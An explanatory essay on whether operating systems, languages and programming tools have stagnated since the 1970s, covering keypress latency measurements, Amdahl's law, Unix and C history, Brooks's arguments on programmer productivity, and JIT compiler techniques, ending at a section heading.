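# Has general-purpose software stagnated since the 1970s, and does it limit what faster hardware can do for AI?

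## What it would mean for software to have stagnated

People who say software has stagnated mean that general-purpose software (operating systems, programming languages and programming tools) has improved little since the 1970s, while processors have become many thousands of times faster. Programmers have made this complaint for decades. Some writers on AI extend it, arguing that faster chips will do less for AI than forecasters expect if the software running on them barely improves.

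A modern computer can take longer to respond to a key press than one from the 1970s, which helps explain the complaint. In 2017 the engineer Dan Luu used a high-speed camera to time how long old and new computers took to show a character on the screen after he pressed a key. In his results, which The Mac Observer reprinted, a Commodore PET personal computer, dated 1977 in the table, took 60 milliseconds. A PowerSpec G405 desktop from 2017, running Windows 10, took 200 milliseconds. The PET had a 1 MHz processor with about 3,500 transistors. The PowerSpec was, until October 2017, the fastest machine anyone could buy for running a single sequence of instructions.

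Software is not the only cause of that gap. Luu ran the PowerSpec's baseline test on a display that refreshed only 30 times a second. On another PC, he found a delay of about 2.5 screen refreshes whatever the refresh rate. If the PowerSpec behaved the same way, waiting for the screen would account for about 80 of its 200 milliseconds. Some of that wait may still be due to software, which partly determines how many frames a computer queues before showing one. The PowerSpec also runs many programs at once, which the PET did not. Whether the gap is evidence of stagnation depends on which of at least four meanings of the word one has in mind.

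### Four claims under one word

Some people who say software has stagnated mean that there have been few new ideas in systems software, the operating systems, compilers and other programs that exist to run programs. Rob Pike, who had worked on Unix at Bell Labs, argued this in a 2000 talk, about thirty years after Unix began.

Others mean that software efficiency, the useful work a program gets from a given amount of hardware, has fallen. Herb Sutter (2004), in *The Free Lunch Is Over*, repeated an industry joke about it: "Andy giveth, and Bill taketh away." Andy is Andy Grove of Intel, which made the processors, and Bill is Bill Gates of Microsoft, whose software used up their speed. Sutter's explanation of the joke covers two cases, and efficiency falls only in the second. Given a processor ten times as fast, programmers usually find ten times as much for it to do, or else they feel free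 to do the old work ten times less efficiently.

Stagnation can also refer to programming productivity, the working software produced per unit of human labour. The complaint is that a team of programmers today doesn't build things much faster than a team did decades ago. Finally, users complain that all this computing power has added little to what they can accomplish with a computer.

These claims don't have to be true together. *Who cares about software performance?* (2023) gives the example of the 1984 Macintosh, on which Apple devoted an unprecedented share of the machine's capacity to the user interface. Efficiency fell, if measured by the processing left for the user's document, but people could now use a computer without memorising commands. The programming language Python also gives up efficiency for convenience, in this case the programmer's. An integer in Python takes up 24 bytes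 instead of 4, according to *Computer Architecture Today*, the blog of the professional group SIGARCH, because each one carries a record of its type and of how many other things refer to it. A great many programmers use Python anyway, presumably because it saves them time.

Efficiency can also jump without any new ideas. In an MIT lecture, Xuhao Chen (2025), in *Software Performance Engineering*, multiplied two large matrices with a plain Python program, which took nearly six hours. A carefully tuned version in the language C took 0.39 seconds on the same machine, a speedup of 53,292 times, using textbook techniques such as reordering loops so that data stays in fast memory. (Chen warns that matrix multiplication is an exception, and most programs have much less to gain.)

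Speed gains also don't always reach the user. Luu found that developers of terminal programs, the text windows in which programmers type commands, had worked on how much text per second their programs could print. He thought this was not really useful to anyone, and they had not measured the delay after a keypress. Conversely, users could accomplish far more than in 1977 even if programmers were no more productive, because a program written once can go to a hundred million people instead of a thousand.

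### The layers between a transistor and a result

A computer can spend time in any of several layers of hardware and software. The chip is at the bottom, and its transistors carry out machine instructions such as adding two numbers or fetching a value from memory. The operating system shares the processor, memory, files and devices among programs. Programs use system calls to have its privileged core, the kernel, do things they aren't allowed to do themselves, such as reading a file. Programmers rarely write machine instructions directly. Either a compiler translates their source code into machine instructions before it runs, or an interpreter carries out the code bit by bit without first translating the whole. Libraries supply ready-made code for common jobs like drawing a button. The application, such as a browser or a word processor, sits on top.

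Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) argue in *There's plenty of room at the Top* that future gains in speed will have to come from the upper part of this stack, because silicon transistors cannot shrink much further. Their "Top" includes software, algorithms and hardware architecture, and the "Bottom" is semiconductor physics and manufacturing. They expect the gains at the Top to be substantial but uneven and sporadic, with diminishing returns.

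A touch on an iPhone passes through several layers of hardware and software, and their delays add up. Andy Matuschak, a former Apple engineer, sketched the path for Luu from what he called out-of-date memory. The touch panel scans for fingers at intervals, which can delay detection by up to 8 milliseconds. The kernel passes the event to a system program, which sends it to the right application. A library spends another 1 or 2 milliseconds processing the event, and the application then usually takes many milliseconds to determine its response. It sends the result to a separate drawing program, which passes it to the graphics chip, which fills a buffer that is later shown on the screen. Matuschak put the computation at a few milliseconds. Most of the delay comes from handoffs between programs, from programs waiting for each other to release shared data, and from scanning cycles that don't line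 up.

The Apple IIe, which at 30 milliseconds was the fastest machine Luu tested, has almost none of this. A short piece of code writes the character into display memory, and the screen shows it on the next scan. Luu blames complexity for the difference, but he doesn't think all of it is waste. The handoffs let a programmer write an application without knowing what else will be running on the machine. He also points out that the devices that have returned to 1980s response times, such as the iPad Pro, did so with more complex engineering.

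A faster processor helps little with delays of this kind because of the difference between latency, the time one operation takes, and throughput, the number of operations completed per second. For example, a cargo ship full of hard disks has very high throughput but a latency of weeks.

David Patterson's *Latency Lags Bandwidth* (2004) compared improvements in latency and bandwidth (throughput for data) across two decades of hardware. In processors and networks, bandwidth had improved by a factor of 1,000 to 2,000, but latency by only 20 to 40. Memory and disks showed the same pattern with smaller gains. His rule of thumb was that latency improves by at most 20 to 40% each time bandwidth doubles. He attributed this partly to physical limits, since signals take time to cross a distance no matter how many transistors are added. He also pointed to design choices such as buffers, which raise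 throughput by letting work queue up but make everything in the queue wait longer. The operating system adds further delay because a program has to go through it to send a message. That overhead is trivial for a large message but can be much of the latency of a short one.

### Moore's law and the end of rising clock speeds

Moore's law is about the number of transistors on a chip, not speed. The Computer History Museum, in *"Moore's Law" Predicts the Future of Integrated Circuits*, traces it to Gordon Moore of Fairchild Semiconductor, who drew a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964. In 1965 he projected that the number of components on the most economical chip would double every year and reach 65,000 by 1975. In 1975, when he was at Intel, he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years.

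For about three decades, more transistors also meant more speed. Smaller transistors switched faster and used less power, so manufacturers could raise the clock rate (the number of basic steps a processor takes per second) without overheating the chip. Chen compares Apple computers that sold at similar prices. The Apple II of 1977 ran at 1 MHz and the Power Macintosh G5 of 2004 ran at 1.8 GHz, 1,800 times the clock rate. Old programs ran faster on each new machine without anyone rewriting them, which Sutter called a "free lunch".

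The rapid growth in clock rates ended in the early 2000s. Sutter noted that Intel had reached 2 GHz in August 2001 and that, on the earlier trend, 10 GHz chips should have been on sale by early 2005. When he wrote, Intel was at 3.4 GHz and had just abandoned its plans for a 4 GHz chip. The obstacles were heat, power consumption and current leaking through the transistors, and they remain. *Rumor Claims Intel Coyote Cove P-Cores For Nova Lake CPUs Have Higher IPC*, an April 2026 Wccftech article, gave the peak clock rate of the fastest current desktop chips as 5.7 GHz, and that of an earlier Intel line as slightly above 6 GHz. Both are less than double the 3.4 GHz Intel had reached more than twenty years before.

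A processor's speed depends on how much work it does in each clock cycle as well as on its clock rate. PC Gamer reported in 2026 that AMD's next server chips would have about the same 5 GHz maximum as the previous generation, while AMD advertised up to 1.8 times the performance. The magazine didn't know what the 1.8 referred to, but guessed that part of it came from more instructions per cycle.

But most of the new transistors went into parallel hardware. Manufacturers put several processors, called cores, on one chip, and a program gains from the extra cores only if someone has divided its work into parts that can run at the same time. Sutter gave the example of a 100-core chip. An ordinary single-threaded program, which does its work in a single sequence, can use at most a hundredth of that chip's throughput.

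Dividing a program's work badly among cores can make it slower than running it on one core. Chen's matrix program, compiled with optimisation, took 55 seconds on one core of an 18-core machine. Running one of its loops in parallel cut that to about 3 seconds, close to the ideal 18-fold speedup. With a different choice of parallel loops, it took 532 seconds, nearly ten times as long as on a single core.

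### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl (1967) described a limit on how much even good parallel code can speed up a computer. He observed that about 40% of the instructions computers executed were for "housekeeping", meaning moving and organising data, and that this work seemed to be sequential. A machine built for one purpose might halve that share, but was unlikely to cut it to a third. He therefore argued that throughput could rise only five to seven times, however fast the rest of the work became.

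The formula that now bears his name takes a few lines. Suppose a task takes time T, and some improvement makes a fraction p of it s times faster. The untouched part still takes (1 − p)T, and the improved part now takes pT/s. Dividing the old time by the new gives the speedup of the whole:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows without limit, p/s shrinks to nothing and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − p).

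One example, from Saylor Academy's teaching material, is a program that takes 20 hours to run, one of which cannot be parallelised, so p is 0.95. If the other 19 hours run ten times faster, the job takes 2.9 hours, a speedup of 6.9. At a hundred times faster it takes 1.19 hours, a speedup of 16.8, and at a thousand times faster the speedup is 19.6. However much hardware speeds up those 19 hours, the job still needs the one serial hour, so the speedup cannot exceed 20. When the parallel part runs a hundred times faster, the serial hour already makes up 84% of the running time. Doubling the speed of the parallel part from there would raise the overall speedup only to about 18, whereas halving the serial hour would raise it to 29.

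This is the precise form of the worry that software holds hardware back. The part of a job that faster chips don't speed up may be badly written software, a disk, or a person reading the output, but only its share of the total time matters in the formula.

In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, John Gustafson (1988) objected that the formula assumes a task of fixed size. He worked at Sandia National Laboratories on a machine with 1,024 processors, and the serial share of his three physics programs was 0.4 to 0.8%. For those figures, Amdahl's formula gives speedups of roughly 110 to 200, but Gustafson reported 1,016 to 1,021. He had made the problems bigger to suit the machine, as scientists do when they get a better computer, by using a finer grid or simulating more time steps. Enlarging a problem this way adds parallel work but, to a first approximation, no serial work. If s′ is the serial share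 of the time on the parallel machine and N is the number of processors, the speedup over a single processor doing the same enlarged job is s′ + (1 − s′)N, which keeps rising with N.

Both formulas are correct. Amdahl's applies when someone wants the same result sooner, and Gustafson's applies when someone wants a larger result in the same time. Showing one character after a keypress is a fixed task, so Amdahl's formula applies to it.

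### What one would have to measure

The obvious way to test the claim about new ideas is to find out when the main mechanisms of widely used operating systems and languages first appeared, and how much of the research since then made it into products. This takes a lot of judgement. Two historians could disagree about whether a feature is new or a refinement of an old one, and a design may last fifty years because it was a good one.

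Efficiency is the easiest of the four to test. One can run an old and a new version of a program on the same machine, give them the same job, and compare both latency and throughput. For operating systems, one can time a basic operation, such as a system call, on successive generations of machines and see whether it speeds up as much as the processor does. Chen's factor of 53,292 measures the gap between careless and careful code at one date, but showing that efficiency has fallen requires measurements from at least two.

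Measuring productivity requires counting the working software produced per hour of labour over several decades, and nobody has a good unit for the software. Lines of code are unsuitable because the same program can take ten lines in one language and a hundred in another, and a programmer who reuses a library may write almost nothing. A better test gives comparable teams the same specification and different tools, then checks that what they deliver works. Such trials are expensive and tend to be small.

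What users can accomplish is furthest from what processor benchmarks measure. Assessing it requires knowing how long people take to do real tasks, how many mistakes they make, and which tasks they can do now that they could not do before at any price. The evidence is thin even for typing. Luu writes that added delay makes people less accurate at simple tasks, but Ink & Switch, a software research lab, knew of no study that measured the smallest typing delay people notice. Without one, it is hard to say how much the PowerSpec's extra 140 milliseconds hinder someone typing.

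## 1969–1995: Unix, C and the limits on programming productivity

People who argue that systems software has had few new ideas since the 1970s usually point to Unix. Programmers at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, began writing it in 1969, and systems derived from it or modeled on it now run most of the world's phones and servers. Over the same decades Frederick Brooks, who had managed a much larger operating system project at IBM, explained why he thought programming productivity would never grow as fast as hardware speed.

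### What Unix fixed in place

Bell Labs had been building an ambitious system called Multics with MIT and General Electric, but by 1969 its managers had concluded that it would arrive too late and cost too much. Ken Thompson started again on a small PDP-7 computer with 8K words of memory, and Dennis Ritchie and others joined him. *The Development of the C Language* (Ritchie, 1993) lists the ideas from Multics that Thompson included in his plans: processes, a tree of directories for files, a command interpreter that runs as an ordinary program, plain text files and a general way to access devices. Several ideas that people credit to Unix therefore date from the 1960s.

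A process is a running program together with its memory and open files. In Unix, a process starts another with a system call named fork, which splits the process into two copies, a parent and a child. Fork returns zero to the child and the child's identification number to the parent, so each copy can tell which one it is. The child can then replace its own code with a different program, while keeping its open files, by making a second call, which Ritchie and Thompson name execute in *The UNIX Time-Sharing System*. The shell, the program that reads a user's typed commands, needs little more than these two calls. It forks, the child switches to the program the user asked for, and the shell waits for the child to finish before asking for another command.

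A Unix file is a sequence of bytes, and the operating system imposes no further structure on it. Other systems of the time divided files into "records". *A Retrospective* (Ritchie, 1978) lists the irrelevance of this notion among the points about Unix worth discussing. Devices look like files too. A program writes to the magnetic tape drive by writing to the file /dev/mt, with the same system call it would use for a file on disk.

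Pipes extend this to communication between programs. A pipe carries the output of one process to the input of another, and the processes write to it and read from it as they would an ordinary file. In Ritchie and Thompson's example, one program lists the files in a directory, a second lays out text in columns with dated headings, and a third queues text for printing. A user connects them by typing their names with vertical bars in between. Without pipes, the user would have to create and delete temporary files, or the listing program would need its own options for layout and printing.

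Ritchie and Thompson wrote that the main Unix system software had taken less than two man-years. Brooks, who led the development of OS/360 at IBM, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975, reissued with new chapters in 1995) that his system took about 5,000 man-years between 1963 and 1966. The comparison overstates Unix's advantage, because OS/360 had to serve a whole range of IBM mainframes and their customers, and Thompson could borrow ideas already developed for Multics. But Unix was small enough for a few researchers to rewrite.

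### C and the move to other machines

Thompson wrote the first Unix in assembly language, which consists of instructions for one particular kind of machine and doesn't work on others. He also created a higher-level language, B, but it relied on an interpreter and was too slow for an operating system. B was also a poor fit for the group's newer computer, the PDP-11, because it treated memory as a row of identical cells, each one machine word long, while the PDP-11 worked with individual bytes. In 1971 Ritchie began turning B into C by adding types, so that the language could distinguish a character from an integer, and writing a compiler that produced machine instructions.

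Thompson tried to write Unix in an early version of C in 1972 but gave up. By the summer of 1973, C had structures, which group several values under one name, and the rewrite succeeded. The new system was about a third larger than the old one, but Ritchie and Thompson found this quite acceptable because it was much easier to understand and modify and could do more. They gave up some efficiency for the programmer's convenience, as Python programmers do today.

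They had cared little about portability at first. But when they moved Unix tools to other computers, Ritchie recalls, those computers' operating systems gave them more trouble than the hardware did. So they moved Unix itself to the Interdata 8/32, and two colleagues then moved it to the far more popular VAX. Because the kernel was written mostly in C, users could keep Unix when they switched to another manufacturer's hardware.

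Unix spread in two main branches, AT&T's own releases and the BSD versions from the University of California at Berkeley. Apple's macOS and iOS descend from the BSD branch through NeXTSTEP, a system that combined BSD code with Mach, a kernel from Carnegie Mellon University. Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, began writing Linux from scratch in 1991, imitating Unix's system calls closely enough that existing Unix programs needed little change to run on it. Google later built Android on the Linux kernel.

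Windows NT, which underlies all current versions of Windows, was developed separately from Unix. Microsoft hired Dave Cutler from the computer maker DEC, where he had helped design an operating system called VMS, and the system his team released in 1993 resembles VMS more than Unix. A Windows program normally starts another with a single call instead of first copying itself, as in Unix. But NT also has processes, nested directories and files that programs can read as bytes, and his team wrote most of the kernel in C.

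Other work of the 1970s has lasted. In 1970 Edgar Codd of IBM proposed the relational database, which keeps data in tables and lets people state what they want to know without saying how to find it. In Smalltalk, a language from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, programs consist of objects, each of which combines data with the operations allowed on it. Most business data is still stored in relational databases, and many of today's most popular languages have objects.

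### Why adding people delays a late project

OS/360 was late, used more memory than planned and cost several times its estimate, even though more than 1,000 people worked on it at the peak. Brooks put part of the blame on measuring work in man-months, which implies that twelve people can do in one month what one person does in twelve. That is true of picking cotton, where the workers don't need to talk to each other. But programmers have to learn the project before they can contribute, and then coordinate with one another. If everyone's part must fit with everyone else's, n people have n(n − 1)/2 pairs to coordinate, which is 3 for a team of three and 45 for a team of ten.

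Brooks gives the example of a job that a manager estimates at 12 man-months and assigns to three people for four months. The first month's work takes them two months. If the rest of the estimate is right, 9 man-months of work remain with two months left, so the manager adds two people. One of the three experienced programmers spends the third month training them, which leaves only two making progress. At the end of that month, 7 man-months of work remain, and the five people can do only 5 of them by the deadline.

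So the project is late anyway, but on these numbers the enlarged team would finish after about 4.4 months, while the original three would have needed five. Brooks gets the same finish time for both teams by adding time for dividing up the work again and for longer testing, but he doesn't say how much. He called his law, "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", an outrageous oversimplification.

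Extra people also can't shorten steps that must happen one after another, and Brooks thought debugging was full of such steps. This is Amdahl's law with programmers in place of processors, except that each new programmer also adds work. The law applies to tools too. Brooks planned a third of a project's schedule for design, a sixth for writing the code and half for testing. On that schedule, a tool that wrote all the code instantly would make the project only 1.2 times as fast.

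### Essential and accidental difficulty

Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, generalised this into a claim about all programming tools. He divided the difficulties of software into essential ones, such as working out what the program must do and how its concepts fit together, and accidental ones, which come from expressing that design in a language a machine can run. He used "accidental" in Aristotle's sense of incidental, not to mean happening by chance. If a fraction a of the total effort is accidental, removing all of it multiplies productivity by 1/(1 − a), which is the limiting case of Amdahl's law.

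Eliminating accidental work can raise productivity tenfold only if that work is at least nine tenths of the effort. If it's four fifths, the gain is at most fivefold, and if it's half, at most twofold.

Brooks believed that the big past gains in productivity had come from removing accidental work, and that most of that work was gone. He reported that most observers credited high-level languages with at least a fivefold gain, which by the same formula means at least four fifths of an assembly programmer's effort had been accidental. Time-sharing, which let programmers run their code right away instead of waiting for a slot on the machine, had brought a smaller gain. That gain had a natural limit, because people stop noticing a delay once it falls below about a tenth of a second. He thought Unix had raised productivity by making programs easy to use together.

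The essential difficulties would remain. Software is complex because no two of its parts are alike, since programmers merge any that are similar. It has to conform to institutions and other software, which are often designed arbitrarily. Users keep asking for changes, and there is no natural way to draw software as one can draw a building. Brooks therefore predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement within ten years. He rejected artificial intelligence as a candidate, though he was thinking of speech and image recognition and of expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists. He thought the hard part of programming was "deciding what to say, not saying it."

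This prediction is narrower than people often take it to be. Brooks expected the innovations of 1986 to produce a tenfold gain if developers combined them. His arithmetic also limits only the gains from tools that help someone express a design, not the gains from avoiding the design work. He recommended buying software wherever possible, because a program that n customers use in effect makes its developers n times as productive. The buyer of a $2 million computer in 1960 could afford another $250,000 for a custom payroll program, but the buyer of a $50,000 office machine in the 1980s couldn't, and adapted the office's payroll procedures to a package instead.

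### Harel, Cox and Brooks's second look

The formula is hard to dispute, so the argument depends on the size of the accidental share, which Brooks never measured. In the 1995 edition he put it at half or less, said this was only his opinion, and noted that none of his critics had claimed it was as high as nine tenths.

In 1992 the computer scientist David Harel published what Brooks considered the most careful of the replies. Harel asked readers to imagine Brooks's paper appearing in 1952. Its author would have dismissed each new technique in turn, and forty years of progress would have proved him wrong. Harel also objected that ten years was too short a period and that Brooks had judged each technique in isolation. Brooks answered that nobody in 1952 could have called accidental difficulties minor, because programmers were still struggling with raw machine instructions. He added that a tenfold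 gain over forty years would hardly be magical. Both answers seem fair, but Harel's example exposes a weakness in Brooks's argument. Accidental work is much easier to recognise after a tool has removed it, so an estimate of how much remains will tend to be too low.

In *There Is a Silver Bullet*, Cox (1990) argued that the answer was economic. He compared programmers, who built nearly everything from scratch, to gunsmiths before interchangeable parts. He wanted a market in standard software components, and had co-founded a company, Stepstone, to sell them. He acknowledged that Stepstone had found useful components difficult to design, document and keep working on new hardware, and hard to sell to programmers who preferred to write their own.

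Brooks agreed enthusiastically that reuse was a way to attack the essential difficulties, but by 1995 he saw far less of it than he had expected. The consultant Ed Yourdon estimated that making a component reusable took twice the effort of writing it for one purpose, and Brooks estimated three times. Programmers also had to learn what was available, and some libraries had more than 3,000 classes. Something like Cox's market developed later, but programmers mostly gave the components away. Objective-C, which Cox had originated, was for years the main language for writing Mac and iPhone applications.

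Brooks changed his mind on another point in *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years* (1995). On OS/360 he had wanted every programmer to see all of the project's material. David Parnas had proposed the opposite, that each part of a program should hide its inner workings from programmers working on other parts, and Brooks had called this a recipe for disaster. He now wrote that Parnas had been right. He also rejected the idea that software had progressed abnormally slowly. Computer manufacturing had become at least a thousand times more productive in twenty years, but it was becoming automated, while designing computers, like designing programs, still took a great deal of human labour. This is a good reason to distrust the usual comparison between software and hardware progress, since the software equivalent of manufacturing a chip is copying a program, which costs almost nothing.

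### Counting what programmers produce

In 1995 Brooks thought his prediction looked safe, but his evidence was mostly estimates from people he knew. Capers Jones, who collected data on software projects, believed that structured methods had tripled productivity between two equivalent programs written ten years apart in the business language COBOL. Yourdon said he saw fivefold gains from workstations and software tools. The consultant Tom DeMarco had seen no organisation reach tenfold. A tripling in ten years is about 12% a year, which is far from stagnation but much slower than hardware. Brooks thought hardware performance for a given price improved perhaps a hundredfold per decade. But none of these productivity figures is for the average programmer, and Jones's comes from comparing programs written with and without a particular method.

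The data on lines of code are older and harder to interpret. OS/360 programmers produced 600 to 800 lines per man-year on the operating system and 2,000 to 3,000 on compilers, so output depended heavily on the kind of program. Multics programmers produced 1,200 lines per man-year, but they wrote in the high-level language PL/I, while the OS/360 lines were in assembly language. Brooks concluded that programmers write roughly the same number of statements per year in any language. If so, counting lines misses the productivity gained from high-level languages.

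Programmers also differ greatly in productivity, which makes a modest trend easy to miss, particularly when the projects and the people change from year to year. In a study Brooks cites, the best of a group of experienced programmers were on average about ten times as productive as the worst. An industry improving by 3% a year would take nearly 80 years to become ten times as productive.

Allan Albrecht of IBM introduced function points in 1979 to measure programmers' output independently of the language they used. An analyst counts the inputs, outputs, queries and files that a program handles, weights each by its complexity and adds them up. Dividing the total by the staff-months of work gives a measure of productivity. But the weights are a matter of judgement, so two analysts can score the same program differently. Difficult calculation also adds little to the score. A chess program, for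 example, needs few inputs and outputs however well it plays.

Reused code distorts productivity measured in either lines of code or function points. Jones found that most experienced programmers had private libraries, which supplied about 30% of the code in their programs, while companies with formal reuse schemes aimed for 75%. If reused lines count for nothing, a programmer who keeps writing 1,000 new lines a month is no more productive at 75% reuse than at 30%. If they count in full, monthly output nearly triples, from about 1,430 lines to 4,000. Neither convention is right, because finding, learning and connecting a component takes work, but less than writing it. Function points overstate productivity in the same way as counting reused lines in full, because they count everything a program does, including the parts taken from a library.

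Official price indices don't rely on counting code, but they are hard to construct for software. Statisticians can track the price of a word processor, but then have to decide how much better this year's version is than last year's. Programs that companies write for their own use have no price at all. When the US government began treating software as investment in its national accounts in 1999, its statisticians valued these programs at their production cost, mostly programmers' pay. This method assumes that productivity doesn't change, so it can't show whether productivity changed.

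Daniel Berry of the University of Waterloo quotes the organisers of a 2002 software engineering workshop, who wrote that there was "no proof and no evidence" that the object-oriented methods of the previous decade had raised productivity. Berry's own explanation was that every method includes some step programmers find painful, which they put off or skip. When the measurements are this poor, a lack of evidence is weak support for either stagnation or steady growth, including the rate that the futurist Ray Kurzweil later used in his forecasts.

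### Why a 1970s design lasted

Unix and C might have survived because nobody had a better idea, because the design was good, or because replacing them would have been too much work. A small flaw in C is clear evidence of the third reason. The symbol & had two meanings in B, and Ritchie gave one of them a new symbol in C. He left & in an awkward place in the order of operations so that the small community using B could convert its programs more easily. As a result, a C programmer checking whether selected bits of a value equal b has to write (a&mask) == b, because leaving out the parentheses changes the meaning. Ritchie thought in 1993 that it would have been better to move &, but by then far too many programs depended on the rule.

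Brooks's point about conformity explains how this happens to whole systems. A new operating system has to run the programs people already have, or its developers have to persuade people to give those programs up. Torvalds kept the Unix interface and rewrote everything beneath it, so the age of a system call is a poor guide to the age of the code that carries it out. The interface has changed too, mostly by addition. Ritchie and Thompson provided no locks to stop two users from writing to the same file at once, partly because nobody at their site kept large databases that several programs shared. Later versions of Unix added locks.

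Switching costs don't explain why people first adopted Unix, when it had few programs and few users. Its design must have helped, as Brooks believed. He listed Unix among products with passionate fans, along with Smalltalk, Fortran, APL and Pascal, and credited each to one or a few designers. Price helped too. AT&T, which an antitrust settlement had kept out of the computer business, licensed Unix to universities cheaply. Good design doesn't guarantee a long life, either. Brooks listed COBOL among the products without such fans, but banks still depend on it, while few people now write APL.

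The resemblance between Windows NT and Unix is harder to interpret. Cutler's team didn't need to run Unix programs to sell Windows, yet it still chose processes, directory trees and a kernel written in C. These may be good solutions to problems that every operating system has. But the team had learned to build operating systems in the 1970s, from the same ideas, so the resemblance would be much the same if new ideas had run out. A better test is whether users ignored a clearly superior system, though that would show only that the industry had been slow to adopt new ideas, not that researchers had stopped having them.

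## From 1984: High-level languages, compilers and just-in-time compilation

According to Brooks, most observers credited high-level languages with at least a fivefold gain in programming productivity. Programs written in them use more machine time, and how much more depends on how they run. A compiled C program loses little speed, while an interpreted Python program can take dozens of times as long to do the same arithmetic. Just-in-time (JIT) compilers, which translate code while it runs, recover some of the lost speed. They are a good counterexample to the claim that systems software has had no new ideas since the 1970s, because researchers worked out most of the techniques between 1984 and the mid-1990s.

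### One addition in Python

C programmers have to declare the type of each variable, so when a and b are small integers, the compiler can translate a + b into a single machine instruction. That instruction adds two registers, which are storage slots inside the processor, and typically takes one clock cycle.

CPython, the standard implementation of Python, does much more work. It first translates the source code into bytecode, a list of simple instructions for an imaginary machine. A loop written in C then reads these instructions one at a time and jumps to the C code that carries each one out, a step called dispatch. In the simplest case, a + b takes three bytecode instructions, two to fetch the variables and one to add them.

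Python variables have no declared type, so a might be an integer, a piece of text or an object for which a programmer has defined "+". The interpreter follows a pointer from a to an object in memory and reads its type, does the same for b, and looks up the right function for adding them. It then takes the two numbers out of their objects and adds them. It also has to check their size, because Python integers can be arbitrarily large. The rest of Python expects an object rather than a bare number, so the interpreter usually has to find memory for a new object and fill in its type, its value and a count of the references to it. Programmers call this boxing. Finally, the interpreter lowers the reference counts of objects it has finished with and frees any whose count has reached zero.

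Leiserson (2018), in the MIT lecture *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, timed a plain Python program that multiplies two matrices. It did about 6.5 million arithmetic operations per second on a 2.9 GHz processor, or one every 440 or so clock cycles. The program spent much of that time finding the numbers in memory.

Compiling each bytecode instruction into the equivalent machine code removes the interpreter's dispatch work but leaves the type checks and boxing that come from dynamic typing. To remove those, a compiler needs to know the types, and in Python these usually become known only when the program runs.

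### How a JIT compiler works

A JIT system normally starts by interpreting the program, because most code runs too few times for compiling it to save time overall. Meanwhile, it counts how often each function and loop runs. Once a count passes a threshold, the system treats that code as "hot" and compiles it.

It also records types. The expression a + b could involve any types, but at a given place in a real program they are nearly always the same as last time. The system therefore keeps an inline cache beside the instruction, which stores the last type found there and the result of the lookup, such as the address of the function that adds integers. The next time, the system compares the current type with the stored one and skips the lookup if they match.

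The compiler uses these records to produce machine code for the types the program has used so far. For a + b, this code starts with guards, short tests that both values are integers of ordinary size. If they are, a single instruction adds them. Compiling many instructions together saves more time. In a loop that sums a million numbers, the compiler can keep the running total in a register as a bare number and box it once at the end. It can also check a variable's type once instead of at every use, and copy the body of a short function into the code that calls it.

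A guard can fail when, for example, a program that has added integers ten thousand times receives a fraction, which the compiled code has no instructions to handle. The system then reconstructs the variables and bytecode position that the interpreter would have had at that point, and resumes interpreting from there. This step, called deoptimisation, means that a wrong guess about types slows the program but doesn't change its result. If the same guard keeps failing, the system discards the machine code and compiles a more general version.

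Compiling a function while a program runs saves time only if the program calls that function often enough. Suppose compiling takes 50 milliseconds and cuts each call from 10 microseconds to 1. Each call then saves 9 microseconds, so it takes 50,000/9, or about 5,600, calls to recover the compile time. A program that makes 1,000 calls would take 10 milliseconds with the interpreter alone and 51 if the system compiled the function at the start. For a million calls, the times are 10 seconds and 1.05 seconds.

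The system cannot predict how many calls are coming. One safe rule is to interpret the first 5,600 calls and then compile. In the worst case, the program ends right after compiling and has taken 106 milliseconds when 56 would have been enough, so the rule never takes more than about twice the best possible time. Many systems do better by using a quick compiler first and saving a slower, more thorough one for the code that runs most often.

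This calculation assumes that a program speeds up and then stays fast. People who benchmark JIT compilers usually assume this too, and discard measurements from the slow "warm-up" period. Barrett and Bolz-Tereick (2016), in *Virtual Machine Warmup Blows Hot and Cold*, tested the assumption by running small, widely studied benchmarks on several JIT systems and using a statistical method to detect shifts in running time. On three machines, at most 43.5% of the combinations of system and benchmark consistently settled at their peak speed. Some became slower, some never settled, and some behaved differently from one run to the next. These were small deterministic programs under tightly controlled conditions, so larger programs are unlikely to be more regular. A program can fluctuate like this and still run far faster than it would in an interpreter, but small differences between published peak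 speeds are somewhat suspect.

### From Smalltalk-80 to JavaScript

Programmers had generated machine code at run time before 1984. In 1968 Ken Thompson, who later started Unix, published a text search program that translated each search pattern into instructions for an IBM 7094. In *Efficient Implementation of the Smalltalk-80 System* (1984), L. Peter Deutsch and Allan Schiffman described a system that generated machine code for a whole general-purpose language. This was hard because nearly every operation in Smalltalk, even addition, is a message to an object, and the object's class determines which code runs. Their system translated a procedure into machine code the first time a program called it. When memory ran short, it discarded the machine code and generated it again later, which was faster than fetching it from disk. Deutsch and Schiffman also introduced the inline cache, which stores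 the last class seen at each call and the code found for it. The stored class was right about 95% of the time.

Self, a language that David Ungar and Randall Smith designed at Xerox in the mid-1980s, was harder still, because even reading a variable meant sending a message. To make it usable, Ungar's group at Stanford and later Sun Microsystems developed many of the techniques that JIT compilers use today. In 1991 Urs Hölzle, Craig Chambers and Ungar extended inline caches to hold several types, for places in a program that handle more than one type of object. In 1992 they described deoptimisation. In 1994 Hölzle and Ungar used the types recorded in the caches to guide the compiler, which made their test programs run 1.7 times as fast.

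Few people programmed in Self, but its techniques spread through Java. In 1997 Sun bought a start-up that employed veterans of the Self project, and in 1999 it released their work as HotSpot, a system for running Java programs. Java programmers declare types, which makes arithmetic easy to compile. But a Java program can load new classes while it runs, and a new class may replace a method that HotSpot has already copied into other code. HotSpot compiles on the assumption that this won't happen and deoptimises if it does.

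Lars Bak, who had worked on both Self and HotSpot, then led development of V8, the JavaScript engine Google released with its Chrome browser in 2008. JavaScript programs can add properties to an object at any time, so objects have no fixed layout. Using another idea from Self, V8 assigns the same hidden class to objects that acquired the same properties in the same order. The compiled code can then read a property from a known position in memory without searching for its name. Inline caches were 24 years old by 2008. Researchers in this field had plenty of new ideas after the 1970s, but those ideas took decades to reach most users.

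### Python's late start

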